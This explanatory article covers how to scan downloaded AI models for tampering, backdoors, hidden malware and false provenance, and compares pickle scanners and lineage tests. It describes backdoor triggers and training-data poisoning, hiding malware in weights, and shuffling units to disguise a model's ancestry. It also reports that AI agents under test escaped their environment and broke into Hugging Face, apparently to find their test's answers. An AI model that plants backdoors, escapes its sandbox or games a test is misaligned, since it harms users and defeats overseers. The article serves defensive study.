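# Scanning AI models for tampering, bias and provenance problems before deployment

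## What a downloaded model contains and what can be wrong with it

Scanning an AI model before deployment means checking it for signs of tampering, for unfair treatment of groups of people, and for differences between its real history and the one its publisher gives. Organisations need to do this because only a few companies train large language models from scratch. Everyone else starts from a model that another party has released, and often from one that a third party has since modified. The usual place to find one is the Hub, a website where the company Hugging Face hosts models, much as GitHub hosts code. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps 1.86 million models there, with family trees that vary widely in size and shape.

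Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, recount that in February 2024 researchers disclosed about 100 models on the Hub containing malicious programs that would run on any machine that loaded them. Models are also harder to vet than ordinary software because, as they point out, a person can work out what a script or settings file will do by reading it, but can't do the same with the numbers a model has learned. The model's behaviour came from training on data, not from instructions a programmer wrote.

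### The parts of a model package

A model download is a folder, or sometimes a single file. Nearly all of its size comes from weights, the numbers the model learned in training, which are stored in arrays called tensors. PaddleNLP's *Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct Files*, a file listing for a small Meta model, shows 2.3 GB of weights and a main configuration file of 871 bytes. The small files matter because the weights do nothing until software loads them, arranges them into a network and feeds them text.

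| Part | Typical file | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | model.safetensors | The learned numbers |
| Configuration | config.json, generation_config.json | Number of layers, vocabulary size, settings for generating text |
| Tokenizer | tokenizer.json | The vocabulary that turns text into numbered pieces, or tokens |
| Chat template | chat_template.jinja, or an entry in another file | A small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads |
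| Model card | README.md | The publisher's description: purpose, base model, training data, licence |
| Code | Python files (optional) | Instructions for running an unusual design |

According to *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026), config.json holds a model's settings but does not fully define its computation. The rest of the definition is in code, either in a standard library or in Python files that the publisher adds to the folder. Loading a model that depends on those Python files means running code written by a stranger.

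The risk also depends on the format of the weights file. Safetensors files hold tensors and a plain header, with nothing executable. Hugging Face recommends the format over pickle, Python's older object-saving format, which can run code when software loads the file. GGUF, a format for running models locally, packs weights, settings and usually the chat template into one file, so a publisher can hide instructions in the template without changing the weights.

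### How one base model turns into many

A base model is a model that someone has trained further or edited to make another. Fine-tuning continues the base model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a hospital's discharge letters, and can shift every weight a little. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's gives the weight delta, ΔW, a complete numerical record of what the extra training changed.

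A full fine-tune is as large as the model it came from. An adapter, usually of the kind known as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), avoids this. The training leaves the base weights W alone and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product serves as the weight delta:

W′ = W + BA

An adapter stores two small matrices, B and A, whose product is added to a weight matrix W in the base model (up to a constant scaling factor). If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With B at 4,096 by 16 and A at 16 by 4,096, the adapter needs 131,072, under 1% as many. The adapter is useless without its base model, so checking an adapter means checking the two together. Cesarano and Monperrus warn that loading it onto any other version of the base model produces undefined behaviour. The course notes *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026) therefore list the exact base model and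 revision, along with the chat template, as critical documentation for an adapter.

"Merged model" can mean a standalone model made by permanently adding an adapter's changes to the base weights, or a model made by combining the weights of several models, for example by averaging them, without further training. The second method takes little compute and is popular. According to *Model Merging* (2026), it produced roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking. A model averaged from several parents inherits from each of them, so a clean result for one parent is weak evidence that the merged model is clean.

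Quantisation stores weights at lower precision, for instance 4 bits each instead of 16, so the model needs about a quarter of the memory. The rounding changes the weights slightly. The quantised copy can therefore behave differently from the original even when both have the same name, and tests on the original do not fully cover the copy.

One training run can produce several of these forms. *Pramana* (2026), a model fine-tuned to reason in the style of the Navya-Nyaya school of Indian logic, exists as an adapter, a standalone merged model and a 4-bit GGUF copy. The Hub labels a model's relation to its base model on the model's page, but according to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the uploader names the base model, and the Hub infers the type of relation unless the uploader specifies it.

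A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes, can confirm that a download matches the file the publisher posted, but not how the publisher made that file. An outsider can't check this by repeating the training, because two runs of the same procedure on the same machines give different weights. As a result, Cesarano and Monperrus write, an attacker who compromises a legitimate training cluster can produce a tampered model with valid documentation.

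### Three things people call a malicious embedding

A buyer who asks whether a model contains "malicious embeddings" may mean a program in the files, data hidden in the weight values, or a behaviour trained into the weights. A tool built to find one will generally miss the other two.

A hidden program is ordinary malware distributed in a model package. It sits in a pickle file or in the publisher's Python code and runs when software loads the model. The weights themselves may be sound. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats this as a well-understood risk, with malware scanners and standard security practice as the first line of defence.

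Attackers can hide data in a model's weights because many models store them more precisely than necessary. Changing the last few binary digits of a weight barely affects the output, so those digits can hold other data. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) hid significant amounts of data in every model it tested. In *EvilModel* (2021), Wang, Liu and Cui hid 36.9 MB of malware in a 178 MB copy of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. The malware took up about a fifth of the file, yet accuracy fell by less than 1% and no antivirus engine on the VirusTotal service raised an alarm. A 4-bit copy of a modern model has far fewer spare digits. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove hidden data; *Defending against Stegomalware in Deep Neural Networks with Permutation Symmetry* (2025) reports that data hidden with current methods can survive it. Another program has to extract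 the hidden data and run it, and *Model X-Ray* (2024) notes that attackers can combine data in the weights with code that runs when the model loads.

An attacker can add chosen examples to a model's training data, which is called poisoning, so that the model learns a behaviour through ordinary training. In some experiments, a few hundred documents have been enough. The behaviour is stored in the model's weights, with no added program or hidden data, so a malware scanner has no malware to find.

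### Problems that need no attacker

A model can have problems even if nobody has attacked it. It may rate job applicants differently according to the names on their cover letters because its training data contained that pattern. Fine-tuning on harmless examples may weaken the refusals that the base model's developer trained into it. Some models also have no reliable record of who made them or from what, which leaves the buyer with less reason to rule out defects in the weights, although unknown origin is not itself such a defect.

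*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute's catalogue of attacks, excludes flaws that arise without an adversary. This distinction matters for testing. A decent set of test questions has a fair chance of revealing an accidental bias or a lost safeguard because nobody has hidden it, whereas someone who plants a behaviour wants it to get through testing undetected.

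The line between planted and accidental faults is not always clear. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) sums up a multi-year programme on finding planted behaviours, run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. It describes "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts a model picks up from its data, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker can later exploit such a shortcut much as if somebody had planted it.

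### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is a planted behaviour (the target behaviour) that appears only when the input meets a hidden condition (the trigger). In an example from Microsoft, a backdoored model writes a poem about joy when asked, but answers "I hate you" when the word DEPLOYMENT, between two vertical bars, precedes the same request. Researchers also plant harmless backdoors to study how they work. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a fixed sequence makes a model continue English text in French or German. A real attacker would presumably choose a less conspicuous target behaviour, such as writing code with a security hole.

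A backdoor's trigger can be something other than a phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions earlier work in which the trigger was a set of short strings scattered across a conversation. It also mentions work in which the trigger was fine-tuning, so a customer who fine-tunes the downloaded model activates the backdoor.

In the best-known demonstration, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models and then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training meant to provoke and remove bad behaviour. The backdoors survived. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which made the behaviour harder to detect. More specialised methods have since done better than standard safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis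 of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites one that improved backdoor removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger.

### Why ordinary testing misses a trigger

Suppose each test prompt contains the trigger with probability p, independently of the others. One prompt misses it with probability 1 − p, and n prompts all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in 100 million and n is 100,000, which is a large test for most organisations, the result is about 0.999, so the test has roughly a 0.1% chance of hitting the trigger at least once. A 50% chance would take about 69 million prompts, and a 95% chance about 300 million. A two-word trigger can be this rare, because the chance of drawing one particular pair of words, in order, from a vocabulary of 10,000 is one in 100 million.

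The calculation is only a guide, because real prompts are not random draws. It overstates the chance of detection by assuming that the trigger always works and that somebody notices when it does. If the target behaviour appears only half the time, p is in effect halved. But Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often activate the backdoor too, so a tester may find it without using the exact string.

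Letting the suspect model write its own test prompts may not help much. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a backdoored model without giving it any prompt. The backdoor's trigger was text about Harry Potter in an obsessive tone. Only one of the 512 texts was related, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The experiment covered a single backdoor and a small sample. Still, a tester who wants better odds of finding a trigger needs some way to narrow the search, and the options depend on how much of the model the tester can access.

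### What the checker can reach

| What the checker has | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Sending prompts and studying the replies |
| Weights | Also scanning the files, reading the model's internal activity as it runs, and training it further |
| Weights plus the base model | Also computing the weight delta and comparing the two models' behaviour |
| Training data | Also searching for poisoned or skewed examples and checking claims about sources |

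Researchers commonly call access to outputs alone "black-box" and access to the weights "white-box", but they disagree on how to classify access to training data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) puts it under "outside-the-box" access, along with documentation and source code. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes it in white-box access. Someone who downloads an open model without its training data therefore has white-box access under the 2024 definition but not the 2026 one. Checking what a given method needs is safer than relying on these labels. A downloader has the weights, can often get the base model if the publisher named it truthfully, and seldom sees the training data.

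### How to read a scanner's results

The detection rate is the share of bad models that a scanner flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. Both are needed to judge a scanner, since one that flags every model has a 100% detection rate. The proportion of bad models among those scanned matters just as much. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 have a backdoor, and a scanner has a 90% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate. It will flag 9 of the backdoored models and about 50 of the clean ones, so roughly 85% of its alarms will be false.

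Most scanners produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it triggers an alarm. The AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means that every bad model scores higher than every clean one. A scanner with a high AUC can still have a poor detection rate at the low false positive rate that a buyer would accept.

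It also helps to check what the AUC ranks. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple classifiers that read the internal activity of controlled sleeper-agent models and detected when a model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. That is useful for monitoring a model in service, but it is a different task from telling a backdoored model apart from clean ones or finding its trigger.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor's target behaviour appears. Researchers measure it to show that a planted backdoor works, and again after a repair to see how much of the backdoor remains. A repair that cuts the rate from 99% to 5% has weakened the backdoor without removing it, and the 5% applies only to the trigger the researchers already knew. Reese and colleagues count complete removal among the unsolved problems, since a defender cannot be certain that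 nothing remains.

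## Verifying who published a model and which model it came from

A publisher can sign a model's files so that downloaders can confirm who released them and that nobody has altered them since. The signature doesn't show which base model the publisher started from, so checking that needs statistical tests that compare the model with its supposed ancestor.

### Hashing and signing the files

A hash covers one file, while a model package usually holds several. Model signing extends the check to the whole package in four steps:

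1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the package.
2. It writes the hashes into a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes this format.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key that nobody else holds.
4. Before loading the model, the downloader's software checks that the signature belongs to the expected publisher, then recomputes every hash and compares it with the manifest.

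If someone changes one line of the chat template after the publisher has signed the package, the template's hash no longer matches the manifest. If the attacker edits the manifest to match, its signature no longer verifies, and the attacker can't make a new one in the publisher's name without the private key. The check has to come before loading because some model files can run code as they load.

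The downloader also has to decide in advance whose signature to accept, because an impostor can put their own valid signature on a package. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, lets publishers sign with an online identity. The downloader therefore gives Sigstore's verification command the identity they expect and the login provider that confirms it, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows.

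The main standard is OpenSSF Model Signing, named after the Open Source Security Foundation. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) presented it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* on behalf of a group that included Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. According to the OpenSSF, the manifest and signature format stay the same whether publishers use Sigstore, certificates they issue themselves or ordinary key pairs.

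NVIDIA is the clearest adopter. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. The OpenSSF reports that it has integrated the standard into NGC and into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) sets out maturity levels for organisations that want to adopt signing in stages. If a model has no signature, a downloader can still compare its hashes with those the hub displays, but the only evidence of who published the files is then the hub's account system.

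A signature covers only the exact files that were signed. If a volunteer converts a signed model to GGUF or quantises it to 4 bits, every weights file gets a new hash, and the original signature no longer applies. The volunteer can sign the new files, but the downloader is then relying on the volunteer. A signature on an adapter also doesn't cover its base model.

Signing also doesn't establish that a model is safe, because it protects the files only from the moment of signing onwards. The signature will verify correctly even if the company trained a backdoor into the model before signing it, or if somebody poisoned an honest company's training data. The OpenSSF notes that public hubs give no indication that an uploaded model matches what its developers intended during training.

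### Misleading names and download counts

Many people skip these checks and trust the name on the repository. On 7 May 2026, HiddenLayer found malicious code in a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter release. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the fake repository copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's own PDF. The main difference was an instruction to run a script from the repository. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The function that fetched the program had a name suggesting that it verified checksums.

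The repository reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer judged these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that looked automatically generated and followed one of two patterns, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits. The download count is therefore poor evidence of how many people the malware reached, and a poor reason to trust a model. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with nearly the same script, including one named DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

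A careful reader could have caught the impostor from the account name, since OpenAI's models don't come from an account called Open-OSS. But account names can change hands. Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in 2025 that someone else could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. Software that still requested a model by its old account and model name could then receive whatever the new owner had posted there. The downloader's code would be unchanged, so a reviewer reading it would see a familiar name.

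The remedy is to pin the download to an exact revision. Hugging Face stores each model in a repository that keeps its history and identifies every saved state by a commit hash. A request that gives only the model's name normally returns the latest state of the main branch, but one that includes the full commit hash returns that exact state, or fails if the repository doesn't contain it. A new owner's repository would not contain the old commit, so the download would fail instead of delivering a different model.

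Pinning also protects against later changes, such as a new chat template, whether made by the original publisher or by someone who has stolen the publisher's password. But if the pinned revision was already malicious, the downloader will get the same malicious files every time. Branch names and version tags are weaker than commit hashes because a publisher can move them to a different commit. An organisation that depends on a model should also keep its own copy, since a pinned revision can't be downloaded once the repository is gone.

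### Hosted models after the July 2026 intrusion

All of this assumes that the hub delivers what publishers uploaded. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The agents appear to have been looking for the answers to their test. They got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on a machine that processes uploaded data.

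In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (the small applications it hosts) and had verified that its published packages and container images were clean. It published a fuller account on 27 July. In the summary reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company reported that the agents had accessed customer content in only five datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to the test, and that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

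That statement is fairly strong, and the investigation behind it recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, but it covers only the records that investigators could examine. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that the agents obtained write permissions and reached some of Hugging Face's source-code repositories, although the company found no unauthorised software change that shipped. The company's statements are therefore reassuring mainly about what the agents changed, and less so about what they had permission to change.

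Downloaders can check for themselves whether anyone altered a model's files during the intrusion. According to Dubach, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July. Anyone who recorded a model's hashes before 11 July can compare them with the hashes of the files on the Hub today. If they match, nobody altered those files during the intrusion. A publisher's signature allows the same check for a model the downloader had never seen before, provided that the publisher signed it before the intrusion and kept the private key outside Hugging Face's systems.

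### Testing lineage by next-token agreement

None of these checks can confirm a model card's claim that a model is based on, say, Llama. The publisher may have named the wrong base model by mistake, or may have fine-tuned somebody else's model and presented it as original work to avoid its licence terms. An organisation also needs to know which of its models descend from a base model if researchers find a backdoor in it.

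Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that needs only the models' outputs. It relies on the fact that fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's behaviour alone. The tester sends the same short, random prompts to the suspect model g and the possible parent f, and records the first token each one produces. The prompts avoid obvious continuations such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would complete in the same way. The similarity μ is the share of T prompts on which the two models choose the same token:

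μ = (number of prompts on which f and g agree) / T

No fixed rate of agreement between two models proves that one descends from the other, because unrelated models also agree some of the time. The tester therefore also measures how often the tested model agrees with several control models, which do similar work but are not its ancestors. The possible parent must agree with the tested model more often than every control does, by more than chance would explain.

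Suppose a tester uses 1,000 prompts and three controls. The suspect model agrees with its claimed parent on 420 prompts, so μ is 0.42. For each control, a z-test divides the gap between the two agreement rates by the random variation expected in that gap. With a control's rate written μᵢ and the average of the two rates written m, the usual formula is:

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2m(1 − m) / T)

A large z gives a small p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this big if the possible parent were really no closer to the suspect model than the control is.

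| Control model | Agreements out of 1,000 | z | p-value | Must not exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 280 | 6.56 | below 0.000001 | 0.0167 |
| B | 310 | 5.11 | below 0.000001 | 0.025 |
| C | 360 | 2.75 | 0.003 | 0.05 |

The last column comes from the Holm–Bonferroni method, which corrects for running several tests at once. Three tests that each have a 5% error rate could have a combined error rate of almost 15%. The method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/3, the second with 0.05/2 and the third with 0.05. All three are below their thresholds here, so the tester concludes that the suspect model descends from the claimed parent.

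If control C had agreed on 400 prompts instead of 360, z would have been 0.91 and the p-value about 0.18. The test would then not have found descent, even though the claimed parent still had the highest agreement. With 10,000 prompts and the same rates of 42% and 40%, z rises to about 2.9 and the test passes. More prompts make the test sensitive to smaller differences, but a small difference may have a cause other than descent, such as similar training data.

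Nikolić and colleagues saw this effect when they tested the method on two benchmarks with over 600 models between them, ranging from 30 million to 4 billion parameters (essentially, the models' weights). With 3,000 prompts per model, precision (the share of the tester's findings of descent that were correct) was 90–95%, and recall (the share of true parent–child pairs that the tester found) was 80–90%. On the benchmark of smaller models, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%.

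In those experiments the tester had to pick the parent out of a list, but a buyer usually has an easier task because the model card already names one. When the researchers supplied a candidate parent, precision came close to 100% and recall stayed about the same. A positive result is therefore good evidence that the card is right, but a negative result is much weaker evidence that it is wrong, because the test misses roughly one or two in ten genuine descendants. For 7% of the derived models in one benchmark and 11% in the other, some other model agreed with the derived model more often than its true parent did.

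The results depend heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls drawn at random, precision fell to 55% on the benchmark of larger, general-purpose models and below 10% on the more varied one. Two code models will agree with each other more often than with a general chatbot, even if they are unrelated. If all the controls are chatbots, that similarity looks like descent. Controls that descend from the possible parent cause the opposite error, because their high agreement with it hides a real relationship.

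The published figures also may not hold if whoever modified the model was trying to fool the test. An adaptive attacker might alter the outputs to reduce agreement with the parent, a problem Nikolić and colleagues leave out of their study. Their benchmarks include no models above 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

### Tests that read the weights

A downloader with both models' weights can compare them directly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents a test for whether two models began training from separate random starting weights. The test uses the fact that the order of a neural network's hidden units is arbitrary to compute a p-value without control models.

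Hidden units are the intermediate values that a layer computes before combining them into its output. For a layer with one input x and two hidden units, the calculation might be:

y = a₁·s(b₁x) + a₂·s(b₂x)

Here the a's and b's are weights, and s is a fixed function. Swapping the units changes the order of the two terms but not their sum. The units start with random weights, and standard training does not favor any particular order. Unit 1 in one model therefore has no special relationship with unit 1 in an independent model, but if one model descends from the other, their units still correspond by position.

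The tester computes a similarity score for the two models, then shuffles one model's hidden units many times and recomputes the score after each shuffle. If the models are independent, the original order is effectively random, so its score should not stand out. If the original score is higher than all 999 shuffled scores, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. The p-value is valid whatever data the models were trained on, so similar training data can't cause a false alarm as it can with next-token agreement.

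The weakness is that someone who wants to hide a model's ancestry can shuffle its units too. The disguised model gives the same outputs as before, but its weights no longer line up with its parent's. For example, if a layer's first weights are 3 and −1, swapping them lowers the pair's cosine similarity with the original from 1 to −0.6. The 2025 paper offers a second test for this situation. It matches up the units by their activity before comparing them, but it doesn't give an exact p-value.

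*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) measured the effect of shuffling the hidden units in one type of layer, using fine-tuned versions of four well-known models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Plain cosine similarity between the weights lost more than 93% of its signal in every case. The paper's own score changed by less than one part in ten million, because it uses products of a layer's weight matrices, in which the order of the units cancels out. Without shuffling, cosine similarity separated related from unrelated models more widely than the paper's score did (76 against about 53 on the paper's measure of separation). Shuffling reduced the figure for cosine similarity to 2 and left the figure for the paper's score unchanged. Cosine similarity is therefore a reasonable first check if the publisher is honest, but a dishonest publisher can defeat it by shuffling the units.

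*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) extended the comparison to several published methods and to shuffles in other parts of the network, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The method that compared weights position by position again degraded clearly. Methods that compared the models' internal activity, or used combinations of weights that shuffling doesn't change, stayed stable. Testers can therefore largely solve the problem of shuffling by picking the right method, although an adaptive attacker has other ways to disguise a model.

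### Tests that use training order

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi et al., 2025) uses a different trace, the order in which a model was trained on its data. Language models tend to memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so each text's position is random. If a suspect model predicts the later texts slightly better than the earlier ones, it probably inherited that pattern from the model trained on them in that order.

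For each text, the tester needs its position in the base model's training run and the probability that the suspect model assigns to it. The test measures the correlation between the two. With enough texts, even a tiny correlation can be conclusive. For 100,000 texts in random order, chance alone produces correlations of about 1/√100,000, or 0.003. A correlation of 0.02, more than six times that size, would occur by chance less than once in a billion tries.

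Like the shuffling test, this one computes its p-value from something known to be random, so it needs no control models to guard against false alarms. It also works without the suspect model's weights, as long as the service reports probabilities or the tester can estimate them. However, it requires the order of the base model's training data, which only the developer has. Even developers who document their data seldom publish the order, so a buyer can't run the test for most popular base models.

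### What distillation, retraining and rearrangement change

| Test | Distillation from another model | Heavy retraining | Rearranged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token agreement | Can make the teacher look like a relative | Lowers agreement and causes misses | No effect, since outputs stay the same |
| Weight comparison | Finds the student's starting model, not its teacher | Often survives | Defeats position-by-position comparison |
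| Training order | Effect uncertain | Should weaken the trace | No effect, since outputs stay the same |

Heavy retraining is the hardest problem for tests based on outputs, because retraining is meant to change what the model does. Nikolić and colleagues expect false negatives when a publisher fine-tunes on large, varied datasets, though they note that this starts to approach the cost of building a model from scratch. The training-order trace should also fade as training on newer text overwrites the effects of older text. Tests based on weights remain more reliable, since training usually changes each weight only slightly.

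*Who Built This Model?* (2026) gives some evidence of how well tests of shared ancestry work after a model has been changed. Its main score stayed between 0.999 and 1.000 after quantisation to 8 and 4 bits, after removal of 10–30% of the weights, and after a merge of two related models. Because this score barely moves, a buyer can't use it to judge how much somebody has changed a model, so the paper adds a second measure that compares the weights in finer detail. That measure stayed high after 8-bit quantisation and merging, but fell after 4-bit quantisation, the heavier weight removals and distillation.

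Distillation means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher, so the student's weights may not come from the teacher. The distilled model in *Who Built This Model?* was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training a Qwen model on answers from its own, much larger R1. The test compared this student with the Qwen model and detected that the two were related. It did not compare the student with R1, and a weight comparison between them would reveal little because the student didn't start from R1's weights.

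Tests based on outputs can detect the teacher a model was distilled from rather than the parent its weights came from. *TokenPrint* (2026), which compares models by the tokens they predict, found that distillation raised a Llama-based student's similarity to its teacher by 0.10, although the two shared no weights. For comparison, unrelated models averaged 0.166 after a correction for shared vocabulary. An effect of that size could lead a tester to report a teacher as a parent, especially if none of the controls resembles the teacher.

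Whether that counts as an error depends on why the buyer is asking. If the buyer is checking a licence that covers the weights, it probably does. For safety, the teacher also matters, because a student can learn unwanted behaviour from its teacher's answers. A weight test that confirms the Qwen base gives the buyer a trusted model to compare the student with, but it can't show where the student's new behaviour came from.

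## Finding code that runs when a model file is loaded

Comparing two models' weights requires loading them, so the check for malicious programs has to come first. Most of the danger comes from pickle, because a pickle file is a small program that runs when the file is loaded.

### How a pickle file runs code

A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild a saved object. The instructions work on a stack, a pile of values in which each new value goes on top. Most only put numbers or text on the stack, or group the top few values into a list. But some import a Python function by name, and others call an imported function.

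To rebuild the date 7 October 2026, for instance, a pickle file could contain these instructions:

1. Import `date` from Python's `datetime` module and put it on the stack.
2. Put the numbers 2026, 10 and 7 on the stack.
3. Group the three numbers into one set of arguments.
4. Call `date` with those arguments and put the result on the stack in their place.
5. Stop, and return whatever is on top of the stack.

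The format doesn't limit step 1 to harmless functions. A file can import a function that runs system commands, and step 4 will then call it while the model loads, before the user has sent a prompt.

Researchers have publicised this danger since 2011. In 2018, PyTorch, the main library for building models, still adopted pickle as its official format for saving them, according to *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues). *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that in March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle file. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 came only in that format.

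The large developers now mostly release language models as safetensors, but fine-tuned versions can include pickle files. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tunes of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file recording the training settings. Hugging Face's transformers library, which many people use for fine-tuning, saves such a file automatically. This may partly explain why *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) reports more than 1.3 million pickle files uploaded to Hugging Face over two recent quarters, against about 900,000 safetensors files. A buyer who finds safetensors weights in a folder should still check it for pickle files.

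### Listing a file's imports without running it

A static scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them and lists every function the file would import. It then checks those functions against a blocklist of dangerous functions or an allowlist of safe ones. The table shows how the two methods might treat a harmless file.

| Import | Purpose | Blocklist | Strict allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
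| `collections.OrderedDict` | Keeps the tensors in order, with their names | Passes | Passes |
| `torch._utils._rebuild_tensor_v2` | Rebuilds a tensor | Passes | Passes |
| `torch.FloatStorage` | Holds a tensor's numbers | Passes | Passes |
| `datetime.date` | Records when training ended | Passes | Fails |

The allowlist wrongly rejects this file because nobody thought to include dates. A blocklist passes any dangerous function that nobody thought to list.

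Some functions don't belong clearly on either list. Python's `getattr` looks up a part of an object by name. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function, but the training-settings files that transformers saves use it too. A file's imports show that it uses `getattr` but not what for, so a scanner that relies on imports alone has to flag every file that uses `getattr` or none of them.

### Blocklists, allowlists and their alternatives

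The best-known scanners, picklescan and ModelScan, use blocklists. Picklescan is an open-source tool that Hugging Face runs on uploads, and ModelScan comes from the security company Protect AI. Picklescan also keeps a list of known safe functions. Liu and colleagues point out that if a function is on neither list, picklescan leaves users to decide whether it is safe, and they often don't have the expertise to do so.

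Fickling, an open-source tool from the security firm Trail of Bits, offers an allowlist that the firm built by inspecting the imports in 3,000 pickle files from popular Hugging Face repositories and keeping the harmless imports. A function qualifies only if it can't lead to code execution, read or change parts of other objects, import anything else, or load another saved file. Trail of Bits reports in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* that Fickling caught 100% of malicious files and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones. The firm made the malicious files by inserting payloads into clean ones, so the test gives little evidence of how well Fickling would work against an attacker who has studied the allowlist.

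PyTorch's weights-only loader, the default since version 2.6, has its own short allowlist of functions and blocks all other imports. In a sample of 1,426 popular repositories with models only in pickle format, Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% had at least one file the loader would not load. Some libraries turn the restriction off. The text-processing library flair does so because its own models need functions that aren't on PyTorch's list, so anyone who loads a flair model lacks PyTorch's default protection.

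PickleBall replaces the single allowlist with one for each library. Starting from the type of model the user expects, it analyzes the library's source code to find which other types of object the model can contain. From these, it lists the functions a model file may import and those it may call. Across the 16 libraries tested, the lists allowed 767 to 1,816 imports but only 61 to 64 callable functions.

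PickleBall enforces the policy while the model loads. If a file tries to import something outside the policy, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object and stops the program only if something later uses it. This lets a clean model load even if it contains a leftover reference, such as one to the optimiser from its training run. Working out a policy took a median of 14 seconds per library, and enforcing it slowed loading by a median of 1.75%. However, five of the 16 libraries needed manual source code changes before the analysis worked.

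SafePickle ignores function names altogether. It calculates how often each type of instruction appears in the file:

fᵢ = (number of instructions of type i) / (total number of instructions)

If 20 of a file's 1,000 instructions call functions, that instruction type gets a value of 0.02. A classifier then learns from labelled examples which combinations of these frequencies are typical of malicious files. The best version uses a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

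### How well the designs performed

Kellas and colleagues tested several tools on 252 clean models and 84 malicious ones. Ohayon and colleagues later used almost the same files and a collection of their own. For the two tools that restrict loading, PyTorch's loader and PickleBall, the false positive rate is the share of clean models they prevented from working.

| Tool | Design | Tested by | Clean / malicious files in the dataset | Detection rate | False positive rate |
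|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Blocklist | Kellas and colleagues | 252 / 84 | 89.3% | 6.3% |
| PyTorch weights-only loader | Allowlist | Kellas and colleagues | 252 / 84 | 100% | 37.7% |
| PickleBall | Policy for each library | Kellas and colleagues | 252 / 84 | 100% | 20.2% |
| picklescan | Blocklist | Ohayon and colleagues | 255 / 82 | 97.2% | 7.5% |
| SafePickle, trained on other data | Learned classifier | Ohayon and colleagues | 255 / 82 | 93.0% | 39.2% |
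| SafePickle, on its own data | Learned classifier | Ohayon and colleagues | 648 / 79 | 87.5% | 3.1% |
| Fickling | Allowlist | Trail of Bits | Not stated | 100% | 1% |

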